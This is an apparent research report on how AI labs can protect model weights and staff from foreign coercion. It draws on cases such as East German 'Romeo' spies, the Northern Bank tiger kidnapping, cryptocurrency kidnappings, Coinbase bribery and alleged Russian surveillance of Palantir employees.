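*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that labs can protect national security and still recruit the best researchers abroad if they vet people according to risk. One way to do this is to base vetting on the job, asking everyone who can reach the weights, wherever they were born, about debts, undisclosed outside work and relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. The question about relatives would still affect Chinese-born staff more than most, so it matters how the lab uses the answer. It could agree with the employee in advance whom to call if a relative is threatened, instead of refusing them the job.

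Two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, would help an employee under threat because they could truthfully tell the attacker that they can't copy the weights alone. The attacker would have to find and coerce a colleague as well. The rule doesn't protect insights that an employee remembers, so a lab would also need to limit how many secret projects each person knows about.

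Staff need a confidential way to report a threat and some assurance about what will happen after they do. A lab could move the employee to less sensitive work on full pay while it investigates, which would make them less useful to the attacker without punishing them. It could also help them contact the FBI, which has a website for people stalked or intimidated by foreign governments. Neither the lab nor the FBI can protect a relative in China, and an employee who knows this may decide to say nothing. This is a strong reason to have controls that work even when nobody reports a threat.

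The GE engineer hid his talk because he expected GE to say no, which suggests a simpler change. If a lab answered such requests quickly and usually allowed talks about published work, people would have less reason to conceal them. The lab could also lend every traveller a clean laptop with no company files on it, whether they were going to a conference in Paris or a wedding in China. Anyone who copied the laptop in a hotel room would then find only the slides for the talk.

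## Romantic approaches: East Germany's agents in Bonn and the warnings of 2025 and 2026

An attacker who has no hold over an employee's relatives can try to become the employee's partner. From the 1950s to the 1980s, East Germany sent men to Bonn, then the West German capital, to start relationships with women who worked in ministries and the chancellor's office. The men, who became known as "Romeo" spies, worked for the HVA, the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

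Markus Wolf, who ran the HVA for most of its existence, thought that secretaries, telephonists and clerks could supply more information than senior officials, who often saw only their own part of the government's work. According to the NZ Herald, he also thought that affection secured people's loyalty more reliably than blackmail. Müller-Enbergs and Friis (2021), in *Women Agents in the East German State Security*, add that the HVA found West German security laxer with secretaries than with the men they assisted. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it watched its famous researchers more closely than the assistants and IT staff who handle their files.

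### How many cases there were

The published totals differ, partly because they are counts of different things. Two come from Müller-Enbergs and Friis. The others come from the NZ Herald, the CIA's *Romeo Spies* and the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy*, which quotes West Germany's domestic security agency.

| Source | People counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Secretaries and similar staff convicted of espionage from 1950 to about 1987 | About 30 |
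| CIA | Women prosecuted for espionage over four decades | 40 |
| NZ Herald | Women the HVA placed in the West German government through relationships | At least 40 |
| Müller-Enbergs and Friis | Secretaries exposed as spies, 1949–1987 | 58 |
| Müller-Enbergs and Friis | Romance cases among 499 agents investigated after German reunification | 7 |

Not every secretary who spied had a lover who worked for the HVA. Johanna Olbrich, an East German teacher, was a committed spy from the start. She moved to West Germany in 1967 under another woman's name and worked for liberal politicians until 1985. Yet the Los Angeles Times listed her, under her false name, with the secretaries who had escaped arrest.

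Müller-Enbergs and Friis conclude from the seven cases in 499, or 1.4 per cent, that the HVA neither used romance often nor preferred it. But HVA training material from 1987 described love affairs and close friendships as a proven way to work with secretaries. The NZ Herald reports that 12 of the 15 spies identified in the chancellor's office between 1949 and 1989 worked for the Stasi, and that the HVA had recruited most of those 12 through relationships. So romance could have been rare across the network but important in an office that was hard to enter. The figures for the chancellor's office are probably the better guide for a lab, where only a few people have the access a spy would want.

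### How long the relationships lasted and what they produced

The HVA could take two or three years, or longer, to recruit someone in the West. An interpreter at the American embassy met her partner in 1977 and saw him about once a month for 12 years. He claimed to be a scientist at a company devoted to world peace. She gave him thousands of secret documents and, according to the CIA, never asked what he did with them.

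Some relationships began before the woman had any secrets to pass on. In 1973 an agent met a woman who was on holiday in Bulgaria with her daughter. The HVA later paid for her to learn French and shorthand, which helped her get a job in the chancellor's office, where she stayed late to copy documents. Gabriele Gast was a doctoral student when she met her HVA contact in East Germany. The HVA recruited her in 1968, five years before she joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and its database contains 7,816 entries attributed to her. Müller-Enbergs and Friis think her political views did more than the romance to keep her spying.

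The HVA had 466 women agents in West Germany in 1988, including 141 students and 47 secretaries. A lab that asked staff only about relationships that began after they were hired would miss a partner they met during their doctorate.

The HVA's romantic approaches did not always produce much useful intelligence. Herbert Söhler, a property dealer who began a relationship with a secretary in the chancellor's office in 1956, reported on corruption among the chancellor's aides. East Germany used some of this as propaganda, to little effect. Albert Weissbach spent about six years with a telephone operator in the same office and seems to have learned little of value, although he did identify the secretary whom Söhler later pursued.

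Many of the known cases came to light through betrayal. A Stasi defector exposed the interpreter and her partner in 1991, and a senior East German officer named Gast in 1990 to secure immunity. A secretary at the West German embassy in Warsaw confided in a journalist who was a West German agent. The CIA says that West German officers spotted some of the men by their short haircuts, which were unfashionable among young men in the West.

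### The checks West Germany introduced

West German authorities investigated anyone who wanted to marry a government employee with access to classified material. The HVA responded by forbidding its men to marry the women they recruited. When a woman insisted on marriage, it sometimes staged a wedding. The woman who had met her partner in Bulgaria learned only after her arrest in 1977 that her marriage was a sham. These investigations may have kept some agents from marrying, but they did not stop the relationships.

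By 1987 the government was also showing secretaries a film in which a convicted spy described how her partner had recruited her. A new security form asked single employees for details about their lovers, which partly closed the gap left by the marriage check. The Berlin Wall fell about two years later, so there was little time to find out whether the form worked.

For years the security agency had also put up posters warning that a flirtatious stranger might be a spy. One showed a smiling blonde woman, and some government workers protested that it portrayed women as cunning hunters of unsuspecting men. The poster also didn't match the threat in Bonn, where most known seducers were men.

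### What The Times reported in 2025

In October 2025 The Times of London reported that China and Russia were using "sex warfare" against American technology workers. According to TechSpot, the report's main source was James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting. He said he was receiving many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. He also described two Chinese women who tried to enter a conference on the risks of Chinese investment. They had no invitations but knew all about the event, and security turned them away.

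Neither story involves a seduction. The flattering LinkedIn messages could have come from fraudsters, and the two uninvited visitors might have wanted to hear the speakers. Mulvenon may have had good reasons for his suspicions, but his work on Chinese espionage makes him an unusual target, so his experience is weak evidence of what happens to engineers.

In a more relevant example, a former counterintelligence officer, whom The Times did not name, described a Russian operative who had married an American aerospace employee while running a long-term intelligence operation. The officer called such marriages "so prevalent", but TechSpot gives no figures to support this. Jeff Stoff, a former US national security analyst, described Chinese targeting of start-ups and universities, which does not depend on romance. TechSpot also describes a man who tried to sell stolen Tesla battery technology,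 but that case did not involve a romance either.

The story also prompted jokes online about billionaires with Asian wives. A warning that describes the threat as attractive Chinese women encourages people to suspect colleagues and their partners because of their ethnicity. It also would not prepare an employee for an approach by a friendly European man.

### The labs' warnings in 2026

A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was briefing staff on seduction by foreign spies. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises the report, which followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device. In one example from the briefings, Russian operatives trying to recruit American diplomats sent women with champagne to the diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. This example is a better lesson than the poster in Bonn because it doesn't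 teach staff to watch for only one kind of person.

The measures reported at the other two labs could help against an insider with any motive, not only a romantic one, and don't require the employer to know who anyone is dating. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in what staff do and which documents they open.

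OpenAI's briefings are evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence that anyone has tried to seduce its staff, since the example concerns diplomats. Newspapers elsewhere repeated the warning without adding a new case. Germany's Rhein-Zeitung (2026), for example, attributed it to another newspaper's report.

### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026, news reports made a more specific allegation about Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They alleged that he had had an affair with a businesswoman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang left the company on 12 November. According to Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, the woman's Singapore-based company had obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and reportedly passed them on, probably in part to China, where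 the United States restricts their sale.

Huang admitted to an affair but did not say with whom. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, December 2026) reports that he disputes that the woman is a Chinese asset. *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China has denied the espionage allegations.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on 23 November. It said that, based on recent reporting, he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. It also said that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026) notes in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the board did not identify the officials and that federal authorities were still investigating. Mollman also cites a Semafor report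 that President Trump had joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return. It is therefore hard to tell how much the board's conclusion was based on a security assessment and how much on political pressure.

A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). That leaves open whether the woman worked for Chinese intelligence, because a spy's target may have done nothing wrong. Members of Congress indicated that their own investigation would continue.

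Even if proved, the allegation would concern access to chips. Nobody has alleged that the woman sought model weights or training methods. A proven case would still be a good reason for labs to include their executives in any security briefing on relationships.

### How strong the evidence is for AI labs

Nobody has publicly documented a spy using romance to get secrets from an employee of a frontier AI lab. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights lists seduction as an attack vector, but on the basis of expert judgement. The East German cases show that a determined state can make the method work on ordinary office staff, but not how often any state uses it today.

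The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring. The interpreter and Gast each spied for more than a decade before anyone caught them, and they might have gone undetected for longer if East Germany had survived. Frontier labs have been valuable targets for only a few years. At least one intelligence service has probably tried a romantic approach to their staff, but this is a guess based on motive and history.

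### Why reporting may work better than a ban

A lab rule against relationships with citizens of rival states would have done little to stop the HVA, because its men usually posed as West Germans. One agent persuaded an interpreter at NATO's command centre that he was a Danish intelligence officer. Such a rule would also have punished many harmless couples.

It could also create leverage, because an employee who broke the rule would have a secret, even if the partner was harmless at first, and anyone who discovered the relationship could threaten to reveal it. Söhler used a similar fear in 1959. He told the secretary in the chancellor's office that he had been spying for the Soviet army, that he had to leave for medical treatment, and that her employers would never believe she hadn't known. He said her only protection was to help Moscow. She agreed, and gave the HVA minor bits of information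 for a few months before she left her job.

The telephonist who was deceived in a similar way had told her superiors about Weissbach when the relationship became serious. They checked him and found nothing, because he had taken his stepfather's surname. When he disappeared in 1962, she reported that too, and they did not punish her. Söhler's threat would have had less force coming from Weissbach, because her employers already knew about him.

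Two women are too few to prove that reporting works, and the failed background check is a reason not to rely on it. The telephonist's report didn't stop Weissbach from meeting her colleague. But the lab could at least compare reports if two employees described the same new acquaintance, or look again at a partner who began asking about work.

A lab could ask staff with sensitive access to report a partner only when the partner wants confidential information, offers money for it or asks them to hide the relationship from the company. Many of the women the HVA approached ended the relationship when their partner asked them to spy. A report at that point could have led investigators to the agent, but a woman who expected to lose her job had good reason to keep quiet.

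The promise of no penalty should cover having the relationship and being deceived by a partner. It can't excuse someone who knowingly gave away secrets, but people who have made one mistake also need a reason to come forward. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that agents could threaten a secretary with exposure and disgrace once she had passed on anything sensitive. The secretary who confessed in Warsaw received a shorter sentence than usual because she cooperated, although she had warned her partner before confessing and he escaped.

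Reporting can also harm staff. Some people keep relationships secret from their families for reasons unrelated to work, and anyone who stole the lab's records could use that information against them. The lab should therefore record as little as possible and let only a few security staff see the records. It would still need controls that don't depend on anyone being suspicious. The embassy interpreter trusted her partner for 12 years and would probably have had nothing to report, but a limit on how many secret documents she could copy might have stopped her.

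## The Northern Bank robbery and the cryptocurrency kidnappings: families held hostage

A gang that takes an employee's family hostage expects to get what it wants within a day, whereas East Germany's agents could spend years winning a secretary's trust. Police in Britain and Ireland call this crime a tiger kidnap because the criminals stalk their victims. Banks have had to defend against it for longer than most employers, and they have learned mainly to limit what a frightened employee can hand over.

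### Belfast, December 2004

The Northern Bank kept large sums in a vault at its Belfast headquarters. Two employees, a manager and a supervisor, each held a key. On the evening of Sunday 19 December 2004, an armed gang went to the homes of the two men who would have the keys the next day.

The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* sets out the prosecution's account. The gang held the supervisor's parents, brother and brother's girlfriend at his home on the edge of west Belfast. Men dressed as police officers got into the manager's isolated house in County Down by claiming that a relative had been in an accident. They put a gun to his head and took his wife away in a car. He testified that they threatened to kill her if the robbery went wrong, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*.

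The gang brought the two men together overnight, told them what to do, and sent them to work separately on Monday with phones for receiving instructions. The Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears* reports that the manager sent other staff home early. That evening, a van resembling an ordinary security van collected a load of cash and came back 15 minutes later for another. The gang stole £26.5 million.

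The gang abandoned the manager's wife in a forest in the snow. Murphy (2005), then Northern Ireland Secretary, told Parliament in *Statement by Paul Murphy on the Northern Bank robbery* that she had hypothermia and had to find help in the dark. An official commission that monitored paramilitary groups blamed the Provisional IRA in a report that The Irish Times reprinted in part as *International Monitoring Commission*. The IRA and its political ally, Sinn Féin, denied that the IRA was responsible.

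Prosecutors charged the supervisor with helping the gang and argued that he had changed the rota to put himself on duty. In October 2008 they accepted that their evidence about the rota no longer supported the case, and the judge found him not guilty. The bank said at the time that the crime remained unsolved, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*.

### Why two keys were not enough

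A two-key rule protects a vault from one dishonest or frightened employee, as long as the other can refuse or raise the alarm. In Belfast, neither keyholder could do so without endangering someone he loved. The gang needed more people and had to guard a second house, but by coercing both men it removed the independent check that the rule was meant to provide.

To do this, the gang had to know who would hold the keys, and the trial never established how it found out. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told* reports the defence's explanation that the rota hung inside a door where 35 or 40 staff, as well as cleaners, guards and delivery crews, could read it. The defence also said that a bank employee had told police after the robbery that someone in a pub had asked him about the cash centre three months earlier. An employer that made such approaches easy to report might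 have had a warning.

The keyholders also worked the same shift in the same building, and one of them could send possible witnesses home. Nobody elsewhere stopped them from loading the whole sum in one evening. A second approver in another city, whose name the gang didn't know, would have been much harder to coerce on the same night.

The supervisor's lawyer told the court that one alarm had never been activated and that a panic button was not connected. The manager said he knew nothing about this. He might not have used a working button anyway, because he believed his wife would die if the police appeared. The gang had also told him to forget a lecture on kidnapping he had attended the week before. Employees who have been trained whom to call may still be too afraid to do it.

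### How banks limited what staff could release

In May 2005, Alan Skelton of the Northern Ireland police recommended in *Major Cash Robberies* that the cash-transport industry use staff vetting, confidential reporting, training, set procedures for reporting a kidnap, time-lapse safes and remote monitoring. The table shows how the main controls on a coerced employee work.

| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
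|---|---|---|
| Time lock | The safe opens only after a fixed delay, whoever has the key | The gang may hold the hostages for longer |
| Duties split across sites | Someone in another place must approve the release | A gang that can identify both people may coerce both |
| Duress signal | A code or phrase looks normal but alerts a control room | The employee may be too frightened to use it |
| Release limit | No employee can reach more than a small sum | The gang may not know about the limit or believe in it |
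| Instructions to staff | Employees know in advance whom to tell and what will happen next | The gang may know the instructions too |

A time lock makes the gang guard its hostages for longer, which gives neighbours and colleagues more chance to notice. That risk may deter some gangs, but the delay could be worse for a family already held hostage. Banks therefore need criminals to know about the time lock before they choose a target.

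The Irish police and banks agreed on a set of secret protocols for hostage robberies, but these did not ensure that banks limited their staff's access to cash. In February 2009, more than four years after the Belfast robbery, a gang in Dublin held a junior Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage, and he took out €7.6 million for the gang. The justice minister criticised the bank for not following the protocols, and police met the main banks days later to discuss them, according to a deputy who spoke in a parliamentary debate that November (Oireachtas, 2009). By then, criminals had targeted the bank's staff three times in a year, according to The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff*.

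The minister met the banks' chief executives that month and announced further measures, including limits on access to cash. He said the protocols existed "first and foremost to protect employees" and that the only way to stop the kidnappings was to make them fail (Oireachtas, 2009). In a written answer a year later, he likewise said that banks should make sure employees under terrible duress could not get at large amounts of cash (Oireachtas, *Crime Levels*, 2010).

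A limit that the employee has no power to lift gives a gang less reason to go to their home, and it means the employee doesn't have to decide whether to comply. This is different from asking an employee to refuse a gunman's demand, which would put the bank's money before a hostage's life.

### Whether the attacks became rarer

Northern Ireland's figures come from its Organised Crime Task Force (OCTF), a partnership of police, government and business. They appear in a report held by the university archive CAIN and in OCTF's *Annual Report and Threat Assessment 2010* (2010) and *Annual Report & Threat Assessment* (2013). The Republic's figures come from a written answer to a deputy, Oireachtas (2013), and cover only companies that had signed up to the protocols.

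| Year | Northern Ireland | Republic of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 (April 2005 to March 2006) | 1 |
| 2006 | – | 4 |
| 2007 | – | 5 |
| 2008 | 12 | 2 |
| 2009 | 16 | 6 |
| 2010 | – | 8 |
| 2011 | 7 | 7 |
| 2012 | 2 | 1 |
| 2013 | – | 2 (to mid-November) |

The numbers are small, and the Irish police have revised some of them. An earlier answer gave one case for 2007 instead of five. Still, attacks clearly rose for several years after the Belfast robbery and then dropped sharply on both sides of the border. In Northern Ireland, neither of the two gangs that attacked in 2012 got any money.

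The figures can't show how much of the fall was due to the banks. Police were also arresting gangs, and a few arrests can make a large difference when a handful of groups commit most of the crimes. OCTF still said the most effective prevention was to ensure that no individual had access to large amounts of cash or valuables.

Belgium provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Police there recorded 25 tiger kidnaps in 2005, and 21 succeeded, according to Expatica's *Police concern over ‘tiger kidnapping’ cases* (2006). No comparable later count is available, but bank robberies of every kind fell from 44 to one in the ten years to 2021. Belga News Agency's *Just one bank robbery occurred in Belgium in 2021* (2022) quotes the banks' trade body, which attributed the fall mainly to branches keeping hardly any cash.

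In 2009 OCTF saw some gangs move beyond banks to easier targets, taking cash, jewellery and gold from shops and other businesses. At least one gang wanted firearms. By 2013 OCTF was warning business owners not to keep their takings at home. The safest target for a gang is a person who keeps a lot of money outside a bank.

### Cryptocurrency founders and their relatives

Many owners of cryptocurrency fit that description. Anyone who has the secret key to a wallet can send its contents anywhere in minutes, without a bank clerk, a time lock or a second signature. The owners are often publicly known, and since 2025 kidnappers have targeted them and their families, especially in France.

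In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the French cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, and his partner from their home. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed both captives within about two days. Prosecutors said part of the ransom had been paid and investigators had traced and frozen nearly all of that payment.

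Relatives soon became the main targets in other cases. In early May a gang seized the father of a cryptocurrency entrepreneur in Paris and cut off one of his fingers too, before police rescued him. Less than two weeks later, masked men attacked the daughter and young grandson of the head of Paymium, a cryptocurrency exchange, and tried to drag them into a van. The daughter's partner and passers-by fought them off. By the end of the month French prosecutors had charged 25 people over such attacks, several of them minors.

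In February 2026, kidnappers in south-eastern France held a magistrate and her mother for about 30 hours to extort cryptocurrency from the magistrate's partner, who worked in the industry. The two women escaped after a neighbour heard them calling for help.

The security company CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders worldwide in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before. Nineteen were in France, more than in any other country. The total includes robberies and assaults that involved no relatives, and leaves out unreported attacks, so it is only a rough guide to how often gangs take hostages.

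Storing a key away from home does not protect it if an attacker can force its owner to fetch it, as a case in the United States shows. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged two brothers from Texas with holding a Minnesota family at gunpoint and stealing about $8 million in cryptocurrency. According to the charges, one brother guarded the wife and son while the other made the father drive to the family's cabin, hours away, to get a device that held more of the cryptocurrency.

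France's interior minister at the time, Bruno Retailleau, met cryptocurrency industry leaders in May 2025 and promised them and their families priority on the police emergency line, security checks of their homes and briefings from elite police units. In August the government let company directors keep their home addresses out of the public business register.

These measures may bring police sooner or make the home harder to find, but they don't limit what a victim can hand over. To limit that, owners need controls like a bank's, such as a wallet that requires several people's keys, or a custodian that holds most of their money and delays large withdrawals. These controls protect a family only if potential kidnappers know about them, and a rich owner who has announced a withdrawal delay may still be able to hand over a smaller sum worth stealing.

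### Coinbase, 2025: bribery instead of force

Criminals who wanted money from customers of Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, bribed support staff to copy customers' records, which didn't require threatening anyone's family. The staff worked outside the United States, some of them for contractors. Coinbase disclosed the scheme in May 2025, after the criminals demanded $20 million to keep it quiet.

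The records covered 69,461 customers. They included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or keys, and the support staff could not move customers' money. The criminals used the information to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Coinbase refused to pay, offered the same $20 million as a reward for information leading to arrests, and promised to repay customers who had been tricked. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

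This kind of bribery is cheaper and safer for the attacker than kidnapping. An outsourced support worker earns far less than a founder has in a wallet, and a refused bribe brings fewer police than a missing person. Coinbase's controls prevented the bribed staff from emptying accounts, but its controls on reading records did not work well enough. According to Reuters, one contractor's employee in India had been caught photographing her work screen with a personal phone.

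The theft may also have put customers in physical danger. A list that pairs home addresses with account balances would help a kidnapper choose and find victims, and moving house is much harder than changing a password. An employer that protects its senior staff from coercion also needs to consider who can look up their home addresses.

### Leave, outside interests and personal accounts

Banks also use mandatory leave to limit the damage from an employee who has been bribed or threatened, or who is hiding something. American bank regulators have recommended since the 1990s that people in sensitive jobs spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from work, with no access to the bank's systems. Someone else then does the job and may find what the employee has been concealing.

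Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007. His fraud needed constant attention, and a colleague covering for him might have noticed it. Leave helps much less against a theft that takes one evening, and it would have made no difference in Belfast. It could help with a long-running arrangement like the one Ali Alzabarah allegedly had at Twitter, if his stand-in had reason to check which records he had been opening.

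Banks and brokerages also require staff to disclose outside jobs, directorships and business interests, mainly to prevent conflicts of interest. But a second job can also be a cover for a bribe. Ahmad Abouammo received his last payment from the Saudi royal adviser through a consulting company. He had left Twitter by then, so disclosure would not have revealed that payment, but a current employee could be paid the same way. A disclosure rule lets the employer ask who the clients are, and an employee who lies about them can be dismissed even if nobody can prove what the money was for.

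Rules on personal accounts are stricter in finance than in most industries. Staff of American brokerages need their employer's consent to hold an investment account at another firm, and the employer can ask for copies of the statements. The rule is meant to catch people who trade on confidential information. Heavy losses could also make someone easier to bribe, and the statements may reveal them while the employer can still offer help. But the rule doesn't cover a relative's account abroad, like the one in Beirut that Abouammo used.

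All three rules take time to work, so they can expose a relationship or a fraud that lasts for months but not a hostage robbery, which is over before anyone has read a bank statement. An employer facing force has to rely on limits that are already in place when the gang arrives.

### What the comparison means for model weights

Families are safer when an employee cannot act alone or immediately to deliver what an attacker wants, but it is just as important that attackers know this. If a lab requires two people to approve any copying of the weights but tells nobody, an attacker may first hear of the rule from a terrified engineer and not believe it. A lab can announce that no employee can copy the weights alone without revealing who the approvers are or how it would respond to a threat.

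The Belfast robbery also shows why the choice of second approver matters. Two engineers on the same team, whose names appear together on a rota or a research paper, could be coerced on the same night. Approvers in different places, chosen at short notice, would be harder to identify, and a required delay would give someone time to ask why the request was made.

Limits on volume may protect weights better than they protect cash, because a robber can spend a tenth of the money in a vault, while a tenth of a model's weights is of little use without the rest. If the files total two terabytes and the lab's systems let no more than 20 gigabytes leave the building each day, an attacker would need 100 days to get a complete copy, which is far too long to hold a family hostage. The limit would have to apply to everyone, including the administrators who could otherwise raise it under threat. It would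 not protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can explain to a kidnapper from memory.

After a successful theft, a lab can do less to limit the damage than the victims in these cases could. The Northern Bank announced within weeks that it would replace its banknotes with a new design, which Murphy said would greatly reduce the value of the haul. In the Ledger case, French investigators froze most of the ransom. A lab cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights, and the thief can make more copies before anyone starts looking. Changing passwords and keys can stop further theft, but the thief will still have the weights even if police rescue the hostages an hour later. A lab therefore has to put more of its effort into prevention than a bank, which can accept some losses and concentrate on recovery and arrests.

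Copying model weights also leaves the original in place, so a lab might not notice the theft, whereas the Northern Bank could see that its money was gone. This gives a spy good reason to avoid kidnapping, because a freed hostage will probably call the police, and the lab will then know that someone has its weights. A state that wants to keep using a stolen model secretly, or to steal the next one, would do better with a bribe or a private threat. Criminals who want something to sell or a ransom from the lab might care less about secrecy. No kidnapping of this kind at a frontier lab has become public.

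## Palantir, 2026: a Russian charged with following staff and profiling their families

The Belfast gang could take hostages because it knew where the two keyholders lived and who would be at home. American prosecutors allege that in 2026 Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, helped gather the same kind of information about employees of a technology company in Palo Alto, California. They say he was working for the Russian government. D'iu denies the charges, and no court has tested the evidence.

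Prosecutors did not name the company, but Bloomberg, NBC News and Reuters identified it as Palantir, whose data-analysis software the Pentagon and Ukraine use. The case is the closest recent example of a foreign operation against the homes and families of Silicon Valley staff, though no AI lab was involved.

### The charges

Quinn reports in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* that a grand jury indicted D'iu on 17 November 2026. The four charges are conspiring to act as a foreign government's agent, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents. Miller reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that the second charge carries the longest sentence, up to ten years. To convict him, prosecutors don't have to prove that he stole anything.

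D'iu pleaded not guilty in San Francisco on 24 November, and the judge kept him in custody. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, citing court documents, reports that the next hearing is on 17 December and that he could face up to 21 years in prison if convicted on every count.

### Recruitment and pay

D'iu comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026). Prosecutors say his handlers recruited him through the messaging app Telegram and told him he was working for "the Motherland". In June 2026 he flew from Istanbul to Mexico City, then crossed illegally into the United States. According to Associated Press' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026), he had asked a Russian-language Facebook group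 for help with the crossing, which a trained spy would be unlikely to do.

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court papers. Couriers allegedly brought D'iu three payments of $15,000 in cash, using the serial number on a dollar bill to confirm his identity. Britain's National Crime Agency has found couriers for Russian money launderers using the same system. This suggests that D'iu's handlers had access to an experienced network, but doesn't prove that the network belonged to a government.

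### The profiles of staff and relatives

The handlers also sent D'iu what the court papers call "target packages" on employees, including one executive. These listed each person's relatives, career history and home address, and assessed their "strengths and weaknesses". When FBI agents searched D'iu's home in October, they found profiles of at least three employees and a notebook with ten handwritten addresses. At least five of the addresses were employees' homes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*.

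The published accounts don't explain where the handlers got this information. Much of it could have come from social media and property records, or from stolen files such as the US government security-clearance records whose theft was disclosed in 2015. AI could have done the research cheaply, but none of the reported allegations mentions it.

The assessments of weaknesses are the most worrying part for an employer. Along with the names of employees' relatives, they would help someone decide whom to bribe, befriend or threaten, but they would be of little use to someone who wanted only to learn about Palantir's software. The reported allegations do not include any threat to a relative or attempt to recruit an employee.

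### From cafés to front doors

D'iu's first assignments were in coffee shops near Palantir's office, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*. His handlers allegedly told him to identify Palantir employees among the customers and photograph their laptop screens. The Justice Department has released some of the photographs, which he took at outdoor tables.

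He is also accused of carrying a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to "collect data from any Company employees in range". These assignments lasted between a few minutes and three hours. Once, he left the laptop at a chosen spot in the middle of the night and went back for it later.

The assignments then extended to employees' homes, where D'iu allegedly knocked on doors posing as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. All four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees. The handlers wanted someone to check, which suggests they were not sure their information was current.

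On 3 September D'iu allegedly followed a woman for nearly 30 miles as she drove from the office towards San Francisco. She took back roads and made unexpected turns, but he kept up with her, making illegal turns and running a red light. She called 911, and the call handler directed her to a police station, where she found an officer. D'iu then gave up the chase. A police report described her as in emotional distress.

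Martin notes that prosecutors have not said in their filings whether the handlers obtained any employee data. A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told NBC News that the attempted breach had failed, and Bloomberg reported that no confidential company information had leaked. Both reports may be right about Palantir's systems, but those systems could not have recorded someone photographing a screen in a café. Without the investigation, Palantir might never have known about the pictures.

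### How the operation came to light

The police investigation began with the woman's call. Officers traced the car to a rental company, where D'iu had given his driving licence, and contacted him. He told them he had followed the woman because he wanted to ask her on a date.

Palantir's security cameras had recorded D'iu's car outside the office on previous days, and the footage appeared to show him trying to follow two other employees. This made his explanation much less likely. Without that evidence, an officer might have believed him or treated the incident as ordinary harassment. NBC News also said that an employee had noticed him behaving oddly and reported it, although it is not clear whether this was the same woman.

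After the police contacted him, D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and went to Nevada on his handlers' orders. Several weeks later he returned and allegedly resumed his assignments. Meanwhile the FBI intercepted forged identity documents being sent to him from Kyrgyzstan, including a stolen American passport with his photograph added. It also found that he had used accounts in his own name to search for the company, employees' addresses and ways around border checkpoints. Agents arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the chase.

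### Disposable agents

The FBI said the case was consistent with Russian intelligence's growing use of criminals and other "disposable agents". These are people hired online for tasks that need no training, whom their handlers can abandon if the police catch them. Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026) links to its earlier reporting on how the Russian military used pro-war Telegram channels to recruit people in Europe to spy on NATO and Ukraine. According to NBC News, D'iu's case is the first known since the war began of a Russian spy working inside the United States against an American technology company.

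Hiring someone like this costs little. D'iu allegedly received $45,000, so the $1 million RAND allows for a crime syndicate's operation would pay for more than 20 such people. Hiring an outsider also means no trained officer risks arrest. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese officer who pursued the GE engineer, travelled to Belgium himself and spent more than six years in custody. D'iu's alleged handlers are still unidentified, and if they are in Russia, they can hire someone else.

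It is also harder to prove who an agent's employers are when he knows little about them. The Associated Press reported that it was not immediately clear who had given D'iu his orders. According to the FBI's affidavit, the scheme fits the pattern of a Russian intelligence service, which typically works through proxies. The pattern is reasonable evidence that Russian intelligence was involved, and the choice of target supports that, but strangers on Telegram can call themselves "the Motherland" without working for a government.

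The main drawback for the handlers is that untrained people make mistakes. A professional surveillance team would probably have stopped following the woman once she started taking back roads. D'iu's alleged persistence exposed the operation and put the woman and other drivers in danger. A lab should therefore not assume that a clumsy pursuer is harmless, or that a competent state would never employ one.

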